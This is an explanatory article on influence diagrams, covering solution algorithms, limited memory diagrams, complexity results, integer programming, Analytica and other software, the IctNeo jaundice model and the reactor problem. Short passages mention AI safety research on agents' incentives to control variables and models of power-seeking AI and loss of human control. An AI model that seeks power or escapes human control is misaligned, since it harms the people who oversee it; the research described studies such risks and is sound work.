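The physician's problem has two clusters, {D, P, T} and {P, S, T}. The algorithm sums out the disease in the first cluster and passes the resulting table over P and T, the variables they share, to the second. This message amounts to the four numbers 1.61, 3.22, 0.27 and 7.67 from Shenoy's calculation without divisions. In the second cluster, the algorithm averages over P, chooses T, and adds up the results over S.

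The order of those last steps matters because choosing T before averaging over P would give 9.280, the value to a physician who can see P. The 1994 method therefore requires a tree consistent with the order of decisions and observations, which can make the clusters larger than they would be in a Bayesian network.

The amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the largest cluster. A graph's treewidth is the size of its largest cluster minus one, when the clusters are chosen to make the largest as small as possible. The physician's graph has treewidth 2.

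### Limited memory

The assumption of no forgetting makes many clusters large because it gives later decisions so many parents. Lauritzen and Nilsson's limited memory influence diagram, or LIMID, drops this assumption. In a LIMID, the parents of a decision are exactly the things the decision maker knows and takes into account at that point. The format suits forgetful decision makers and teams whose members act on different information.

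In their example, a breeder tests a pig for a disease once a month. After each of three tests he can pay 100 Danish kroner for an injection, and in the fourth month he sells the pig for 1,000 kroner if it is healthy or 300 if it is ill. An injection cuts a healthy pig's risk of falling ill in the next month from 20% to 10%, and raises an ill pig's chance of recovery from 10% to 50%. The test is positive for 80% of ill pigs and negative for 90% of healthy ones.

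A breeder with full records has policy tables of 2, 8 and 32 rows, which allow 2^42, or about 4.4 trillion, combinations of policies. A breeder who keeps no records and sees only the current result has three tables of two rows each, which allow only 64 combinations. The clusters in his problem stay the same size however many months it covers.

Lauritzen and Nilsson solve such diagrams by single policy updating. The program starts with some policy for every decision, then replaces each in turn with the policy that works best when the others are held fixed. For the breeder without records, it starts from random choices, worth 644 kroner on average. Making the third decision follow the test result raises this to 667, doing the same for the second raises it to 690, and never injecting in the first month raises it to 727. Another round changes nothing. The best strategy with full records is worth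 729, so here the records add only 2 kroner per pig.

No update can lower the expected utility, and if the program picks a definite choice each time, it stops after finitely many rounds. Changing any one policy alone then brings no gain, but changing two together might. Suppose two people who can't communicate each choose left or right, and the team earns 1 if both choose left, 2 if both choose right, and nothing otherwise. If the program starts with both choosing left, it stays there. Starting from random choices avoids this, but no starting point guarantees the best answer in every diagram. Lauritzen and Nilsson identified a class of diagrams, including the regular ones with no forgetting, where the procedure finds the global optimum if it updates the decisions in a suitable order.

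Members of a LIMID team share one set of utilities. Koller and Milch introduced multi-agent influence diagrams to model people with different goals. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes these diagrams as a compact way to represent games whose trees would be too large to handle.

### How hard the problem is

Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2011) proved in *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* that finding the best strategy can be hard even in a very simple graph. Deciding whether any strategy beats a given expected utility is NP-complete even for limited memory influence diagrams (LIMIDs) with treewidth 2, at most three values per variable, and no loops when arrow directions are ignored. Nobody has a fast general algorithm for NP-complete problems, which are the hardest of those whose solutions are easy to check.

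Finding the best strategy is harder than evaluating one. Once a strategy is fixed, the diagram is a Bayesian network, and a program can compute the strategy's expected utility in polynomial time if the treewidth is bounded. If the number of values per variable is also bounded, an algorithm can find a strategy within any chosen percentage of the optimum in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the precision. Mauá and colleagues show that without the second bound, no efficient algorithm is likely to guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum.

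These are worst cases. The same paper gives an exact algorithm that discards a partial strategy as soon as another is at least as good in every respect. The algorithm solved random problems with up to 150 variables and 10^64 strategies.

### Integer programming and the 2026 results

Recent methods use commercial optimisation software for the search. The researcher writes the diagram as a mixed-integer linear program, in which the objective and constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Decision Programming (2022) has a variable for every scenario. *Integer programming on the junction tree polytope for influence diagrams* (2019) instead builds the program from a variant of the junction tree.

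In *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams*, Terho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) shrink the Decision Programming model by merging scenarios that agree on every decision and every observation used in a decision. This works because any given policy is compatible with either all the scenarios in a merged group or none of them. In the physician's problem, the 16 scenarios are reduced to four variables, one for each combination of symptom and treatment, with the weights 1.771, 1.723, 3.059 and 6.217 from the earlier calculation. The software then only has to choose one treatment for each symptom value.

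They tested the methods on a turbine inspection and maintenance problem with nine chance nodes and two decisions. Each row of the table covers 50 random instances and gives the average number of seconds to build and solve the program for the instances that were solved. The limits were one hour and 16 GB of memory.

| Values per chance node | Merged scenarios | Junction tree | Decision Programming |
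|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 6.07 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 42.2 | none solved |
| 4 | 49.5 | 758 (10 of 50 solved) | none solved |
| 5 | 303 | none solved | none solved |
| 6 | 1,111 | none solved | none solved |

With six values per node, merging reduces the number of variables from about 90 million to about 70,000. Different solver settings cut the last time listed in the merged column to 322 seconds. On a problem in which an oil prospector can order up to six tests at once, the new method took 10 seconds, compared with 804 for the junction tree and 1,878 for Decision Programming. With seven tests, the new method took 107 seconds, and with eight it ran out of memory.

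Integer programs can also be used for goals other than the highest average result. *Risk-averse decision strategies for influence diagrams using rooted junction trees* (2024) extended the junction tree method to conditional value-at-risk, the average result in the worst cases, such as the worst 20%. Terho and colleagues solved a lake management problem with this goal and nine values per variable in 1.09 seconds, while the junction tree method took 3,080 seconds. They warn that an observation with no effect on the best average can still matter for such a goal, so deleting it on the basis of a graph test is no longer safe.

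The junction tree is better than the new method when the prospector orders tests one after another, and generally on problems that repeat the same structure each period. The merged program still grows exponentially with the number of decisions and observed quantities.

### Seeing a gauge and setting it

Two Bayesian networks can encode the same probabilities but imply different effects of an intervention. Shachter's example has a fuel tank, its gauge and a mission that needs a full tank. One network has arcs from the tank to the gauge and to the mission. The other has an arc from the gauge to the tank and another from the tank to the mission. In both, the gauge and the mission are conditionally independent given the tank, so passive observation cannot distinguish the networks.

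For example, suppose the tank is full with probability 0.5, the gauge is right 90% of the time, and the mission succeeds with probability 0.8 if the tank is full and never succeeds otherwise. Someone who sees the gauge read "full" should put the chance of success at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, whichever network they use.

Suppose someone sets the needle to "full" by hand. The gauge becomes a decision node, and the analyst removes the arcs into it. In the network that starts at the tank, this disconnects the gauge from everything else, and the chance of success stays at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. In the network that starts at the gauge, no arcs lead into the gauge, so the analyst removes nothing and calculates a 0.72 chance of success, wrongly treating moving the needle as if it filled the tank.

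Shachter calls a Bayesian network causal if this replacement gives a valid influence diagram for any node or nodes that someone could control. Only the network that starts at the tank meets this condition. Pearl, in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, goes further and defines the links of a Bayesian network as causal influences. The arcs of an ordinary influence diagram need to be causal only downstream of its decisions, because a decision must be able to affect its descendants. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives a procedure for adding a value node to a causal graph for each variable that contributes value directly, with arcs to the node from that variable and its immediate effects.

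Researchers in AI safety use causal influence diagrams to study what an AI agent has reason to do. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) credits Everitt and colleagues with graphical tests for whether an agent has an incentive to respond to a variable or to control it as a means to higher utility. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language-model agent draws a causal influence diagram of its task, consults it before acting, and revises it along the way.

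## Analytica, other software and the problems that still suit trees, 1992 to 2026

Several commercial programs offer influence diagrams. Some solve the diagram exactly from its tables, some pair it with a decision tree, and Analytica runs it as a simulation. Analytica descends from Demos, a policy-analysis tool that grew out of Max Henrion's research at Carnegie Mellon University between 1979 and 1990. Henrion founded Lumina Decision Systems with Brian Arnold in 1991 and continued the work there. Some accounts date Analytica's first release to January 1992, and others to 1996, when Lumina released it as a product.

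### How Analytica computes a result

Each variable in an Analytica model has a definition, which may be a formula, a table or a probability distribution. If profit is defined as revenue minus expenses, the program evaluates revenue and expenses first and then subtracts. It handles uncertainty by Monte Carlo simulation, drawing, say, 1,000 random values from each distribution and running them all through the formulas. The profit node then has 1,000 values, which show the average and the spread.

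A node can also hold an array, with a named index for each dimension. Revenue for 10 regions, 5 products and 8 years takes only one node and one formula, though the program still has to calculate all 400 numbers. If a tax rate varies only by region, the program matches the region index and applies each region's rate to all of its products and years. Lumina's introduction to influence diagrams describes module nodes, which open into diagrams of their own and keep models with hundreds or thousands of variables readable.

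The whole calculation runs forwards along the arrows, with no arc reversal. It does not revise the probability of a cause when an effect is observed, so a modeller who wants Bayesian updating has to write it into the formulas.

In the physician's problem, a modeller could simulate 1,000 patients, compute the utility of both options for each, and average over the 308 or so who have the symptom. Treatment is better for them by 0.156 on average, but the difference varies so much between patients that the simulated average has a standard error of about 0.37. With simple random sampling, the simulation would favour the wrong option about one time in three. Reducing that risk to one in forty would take about 21,000 simulated patients, whereas arc reversal gets the exact answer in 49 operations. Simulation is more useful when the quantities are continuous, such as prices and growth rates, because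 exact methods usually have to reduce these to a few discrete values.

Lumina defines an arrow from A to B much as Howard and Matheson did, to mean that knowing A would directly affect one's belief about B, whether or not A causes B. In the software, an arrow also records that B's formula uses A, and the program redraws the arrows when a formula changes. The exception is Python code, which Analytica can't search for dependencies. Analytica's guide to using Python tells modellers to draw those arrows by hand, because otherwise a node keeps its old value after an input changes. In Howard and Matheson's diagram, a missing arrow instead represents a claim of independence.

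Analytica also treats decisions differently. A decision node typically holds a list of options, and the program calculates the outcome of each. To get a policy, the modeller has to write a formula that picks the best option for each possible observation.

Analytica also allows loops, which the standard definition forbids, provided that at least one arrow in the loop has a time lag. For example, a marketing budget can affect market share, which affects revenue, which affects the marketing budget. If revenue in 2026 sets the budget for 2027, the loop can be redrawn to fit the standard definition by giving each variable a separate node for each year, which removes the cycle.

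Recent versions of Analytica have mostly added AI tools and links to other software. Version 6.5, which Lumina was still testing in February 2025, introduced Assista, an assistant based on OpenAI's language models. According to Analytica's notes on version 6.5, Assista can explain a model, answer questions about the software and help build new models. Version 7.0 added the link to Python and a server through which AI agents such as Claude Code can run Analytica models. Version 7.0 was the official release in June 2026. At that time, Analytica's notes on version 7.1 listed changes in development, including a Spanish interface, faster loading of large models, and the ability for Assista to read a paper and build the model it describes.

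### Exact solvers and programs that use trees

GeNIe, from the University of Pittsburgh, and Hugin, a commercial program, work with both Bayesian networks and influence diagrams. They store probability tables and can update them with new evidence. DPL, from Syncopation, combines an influence diagram with a decision tree.

| Program | How it finds an answer | Problems it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Analytica | random sampling and formulas | continuous quantities, many time periods, regions or products |
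| GeNIe, Hugin | calculation from probability tables | diagnosis and treatment, where evidence changes the probabilities |
| DPL | a diagram and a tree together | staged investments, where later choices depend on earlier ones |

Hugin also accepts limited memory influence diagrams. DPL's users are mainly in industries with large, staged projects. The *Decision Analysis Software Survey* from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, lists oil and gas, electric power, mining and life sciences among these industries.

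### IctNeo, a hospital model

IctNeo is a decision support system for jaundice in newborn babies, built by researchers at the Technical University of Madrid with the city's Gregorio Marañón Hospital. In jaundice, bilirubin, a by-product of red blood cells, builds up and can damage the brain at high levels. Doctors usually treat jaundice with phototherapy, which uses light to break down the bilirubin. In severe cases they may give an exchange transfusion, a risky procedure that replaces all the baby's blood.

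In *Structural, elicitation and computational issues faced when solving complex decision making problems*, Bielza, Gómez and colleagues (2000) recount that they first planned an influence diagram with 12 identical decision nodes, for a treatment decision every six hours over 72 hours. The diagram could not express the doctors' rules, so its best policy could include forbidden treatment sequences. Under these rules, for example, a baby could have at most two exchange transfusions, with phototherapy before and after each. A tree of the permitted sequences would have had 1,878 endpoints.

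The researchers solved most of this by combining treatments into single options, such as 12 hours of phototherapy followed by an exchange transfusion and then 6 more hours of phototherapy. That left five treatment decisions with longer lists of options. The program checked the remaining rules after solving the diagram.

The final diagram had 56 chance nodes, 6 decision nodes (one for admission to hospital) and 169 arcs. Some chance nodes had so many parents that no doctor could have filled in their tables. For most of these nodes, the researchers used a noisy OR-gate, which assumes that the causes act independently and that the strongest of their effects prevails. A yes-or-no effect with ten yes-or-no causes then needs 10 probabilities instead of 1,024. Across the whole model, this reduced the number of probabilities to assess by 99.4%.

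Storing the diagram's probabilities took 71,020 memory positions, but solving the diagram with the standard algorithm would have needed about 3 × 10^13 megabytes at the worst step. Finding the best order in which to remove the nodes is intractable, so the program tried up to four million orders and kept a good one. It also delayed computing expected utilities, often until it had to compare options, and skipped combinations that the treatment rules excluded. These changes saved memory but took more computing time.

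*A Graphical Decision-Theoretic Model for Neonatal Jaundice* (Gómez, Bielza and colleagues, 2007) reports that the hospital had performed no exchange transfusions in three years and that babies' stays were shorter. Comparisons with real cases also showed that less experienced doctors tended to treat babies for longer than experts would. These results come from the system's developers, and a comparison over time at one hospital can't separate the system's effect from other changes in care. In a 2011 review, Bielza and colleagues attribute the improvement mostly to building the model, which made doctors think through their options, and less to the recommendations it computed.

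### MTAIR, a map of arguments about AI risk

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project used Analytica to examine whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, a question with much less data. David Manheim introduced a preliminary version in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021), and a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, followed in 2022. The model expands an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. Its modules cover possible routes to high-level machine intelligence, how fast capabilities might then grow, the effects of safety research, and how people might lose control.

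The team planned to collect probabilities from experts and use simulation to estimate, for example, the chance of a particular kind of catastrophe. Analytica suited this plan partly because the team could leave some nodes undefined until later. A Bayesian network would also have needed a number for every combination of values of a node's parents.

The 2021 version was mainly a qualitative map. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a post in the same series, explains that the team had tested its interview methods internally but not yet with outside experts. In one method, participants sort cards bearing AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices. The team started with this method because experts who define a term differently can't give comparable probabilities for it.

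Later projects have been more quantitative. In 2023, *A model based approach to AI existential risk* presented an Analytica model of Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, which multiplies the probabilities of a chain of propositions. It warns that one expert may give a proposition a probability of 15% and another 80%. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, used language models to extract Bayesian networks from written arguments, including Carlsmith's. Meyer says this reduces weeks of work to minutes, but calls the extraction imperfect and its validation preliminary. Most research on catastrophic AI risk was still mainly qualitative in September 2026, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

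### Asymmetry and the reactor problem

IctNeo's trouble with treatment rules illustrates the main objection to influence diagrams, that they represent asymmetric decision problems poorly. A problem is asymmetric if the variables, the options or their order differ between scenarios. The usual example is the reactor problem. Covaliu and Oliver devised it, and Bielza and colleagues work through a modified version.

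An electricity company can build a conventional reactor, an advanced reactor or neither. A conventional reactor earns $8 billion with probability 0.98 and loses $4 billion otherwise, for an average profit of $7.76 billion. An advanced reactor earns $12 billion if it succeeds, loses $6 billion in a limited accident and loses $10 billion in a major one. Before choosing, the company can pay $1 billion to test the advanced reactor's components. If the result is bad, the regulator will not license that design.

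| Test result | Chance of result | Success | Limited accident | Major accident | Average profit from advanced reactor, before test cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.10 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −$7.20 billion |
| Good | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.14 | $0.65 billion |
| Excellent | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | $10.04 billion |

The best strategy is to run the test, build the advanced reactor if the result is excellent, and otherwise build the conventional one. Its expected profit is 0.6 × 10.043 + 0.4 × 7.76 − 1 = $8.130 billion. Without the test, the advanced reactor would earn an average of only $5.496 billion, so the company would build the conventional one. The test is therefore worth $1.370 billion before its cost and $0.370 billion after it.

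The decision tree for this problem has 21 scenarios because each branch contains only what can happen on it. Branches where the company skips the test have no test result, and branches where it builds an advanced reactor have no node for the performance of a conventional one. After a bad test result, the tree has no branch for the advanced reactor.

A standard influence diagram has one fixed set of variables and options, so the analyst has to add artificial values where a variable or option doesn't apply. The test result gets a fourth value, "no result", which has probability 1 if the company skips the test. The forbidden option stays in the diagram, but the analyst gives it a huge loss so that the solution never includes it. As a tree, this diagram would have 2 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 144 scenarios, for the test decision, its result, the reactor choice and the performance of each design. Half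 of them are impossible, such as those in which the company skips the test but gets an excellent result.

These additions do not change the answer, but they create unnecessary work and make the description less natural. In this example, the penalty does not affect the choice, because after a bad result the advanced reactor would lose an average of $7.20 billion even without it. Dummy values cause more trouble when the variable is a parent of other chance nodes, because the analyst has to invent probabilities for those nodes given a value with no real meaning.

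Medical testing is harder still because a physician may choose which tests to run and in what order. Bielza and colleagues give the example of diagnosing diabetes with a blood test, a urine test or both. Their standard diagram has nodes for the "first test" and "second test", each with a result node that has five possible values. This approach would be intractable with 20 tests, since all 20 can be run in about 2.4 × 10^18 different orders.

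### Extensions and their costs

Researchers have proposed many ways to represent asymmetry without returning to a full tree. Smith, Holtzman and Matheson (1993) kept the influence diagram but replaced the tables behind its nodes with small trees, called conditional distribution trees. In the reactor problem, the tree for the reactor choice omits the advanced design after a bad test. This removes the penalty and the unnecessary scenarios. However, the "no result" value remains, and the diagram needs an extra arc from the test decision to the reactor decision.

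Covaliu and Oliver's sequential decision diagram (1995) shows each variable once and uses arcs to show what comes next. A label on an arc gives the condition for following it, such as "no test". The graph can therefore represent all 21 scenarios without a dummy value. But it does not show the probabilities, so the analyst also needs an ordinary influence diagram, in which the test result has four values instead of three. The method also treats utility as a single function, which makes it slower when utility is a sum of separate parts.

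Demirer and Shenoy's sequential valuation network combines those sequencing arcs with extra nodes for probabilities, utilities and constraints. It needs neither a dummy value nor a second diagram, and it can keep the parts of the utility separate. The drawing is more crowded, with 15 nodes for the reactor problem against 8 in the influence diagram. If ten tests can be done in any order, the network also has to show every possible sequence. A sequential influence diagram avoids this by putting the tests in a cluster with no fixed order, but the problem can still be intractable.

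In 2011, Bielza and colleagues knew of no commercial software for sequential decision diagrams, sequential valuation networks or sequential influence diagrams. Díez, Luque and colleagues wrote in *Decision analysis networks* (2014) that nobody had used any of the earlier formalisms for asymmetric problems in a real-world application. They also argued that virtually all real decision problems are asymmetric, including any in which the decision maker can pay for information. By that standard, the oil prospector's decision about a seismic test is asymmetric too. IctNeo's designers did use an influence diagram for an asymmetric problem, but it took them a lot of extra work.

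Díez and colleagues proposed decision analysis networks while working on how to stage lung cancer. Luque had already built an influence diagram for that problem, equivalent to a tree with about 10,000 branches. In a decision analysis network, an arc can have a restriction, for example that a bad test result rules out the advanced reactor. It can also show that a choice reveals a fact, as ordering a blood test reveals the result. If the order of the tests is open, converting the network to a tree adds a decision about which to do first. Users can build and solve these networks in OpenMarkov, a free program. The notation is more complicated than that of influence diagrams, because an arc can have five meanings instead of three.

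The reactor problem hardly needs any of these formats. Its tree fits on a page once the repeated sub-trees are merged, and the tree shows which choices are available in each situation. The extensions are more useful for problems that are both asymmetric and too large to draw as trees.

### Who uses influence diagrams

Medicine is the source of many textbook examples, but Pauker and Wong, cited by Bielza and colleagues, found that influence diagrams spread slowly in the medical literature, where decision trees remained dominant. Asymmetry may be part of the reason, since most medical decisions involve optional tests and treatments that rule out others.

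Influence diagrams are used more widely in other fields, but their use is hard to measure. Bielza and colleagues conclude that people have accepted the diagrams in business, chemistry and environmental science as well as medicine. They base this partly on the fact that companies sell software for the diagrams, and they concede that published applications do not show which systems people use and which are only research prototypes.

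Practitioners mainly argue that influence diagrams help people talk to one another. Dennis Buede, a decision analyst, considers them almost as indispensable as a laptop. A practitioner writing for INFORMS (2008) found that models gave people from different backgrounds a common language, but that a complex spreadsheet could be understood only by its author. The article presents Analytica as a remedy.

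According to *A model based approach to AI existential risk*, 22 organisations, including oil companies, environmental groups and fishermen, had disagreed for decades about how to decommission oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. After analysts introduced a decision model, 20 of the 22 agreed on a plan, which California then made law.

These accounts come from people who build or favour such models. None compares a group that used an influence diagram with a similar group that used a tree, so they can't show how much the diagram itself contributed. The Santa Barbara agreement, for example, may have resulted more from the negotiations around the model or from a plan that suited most of the parties.
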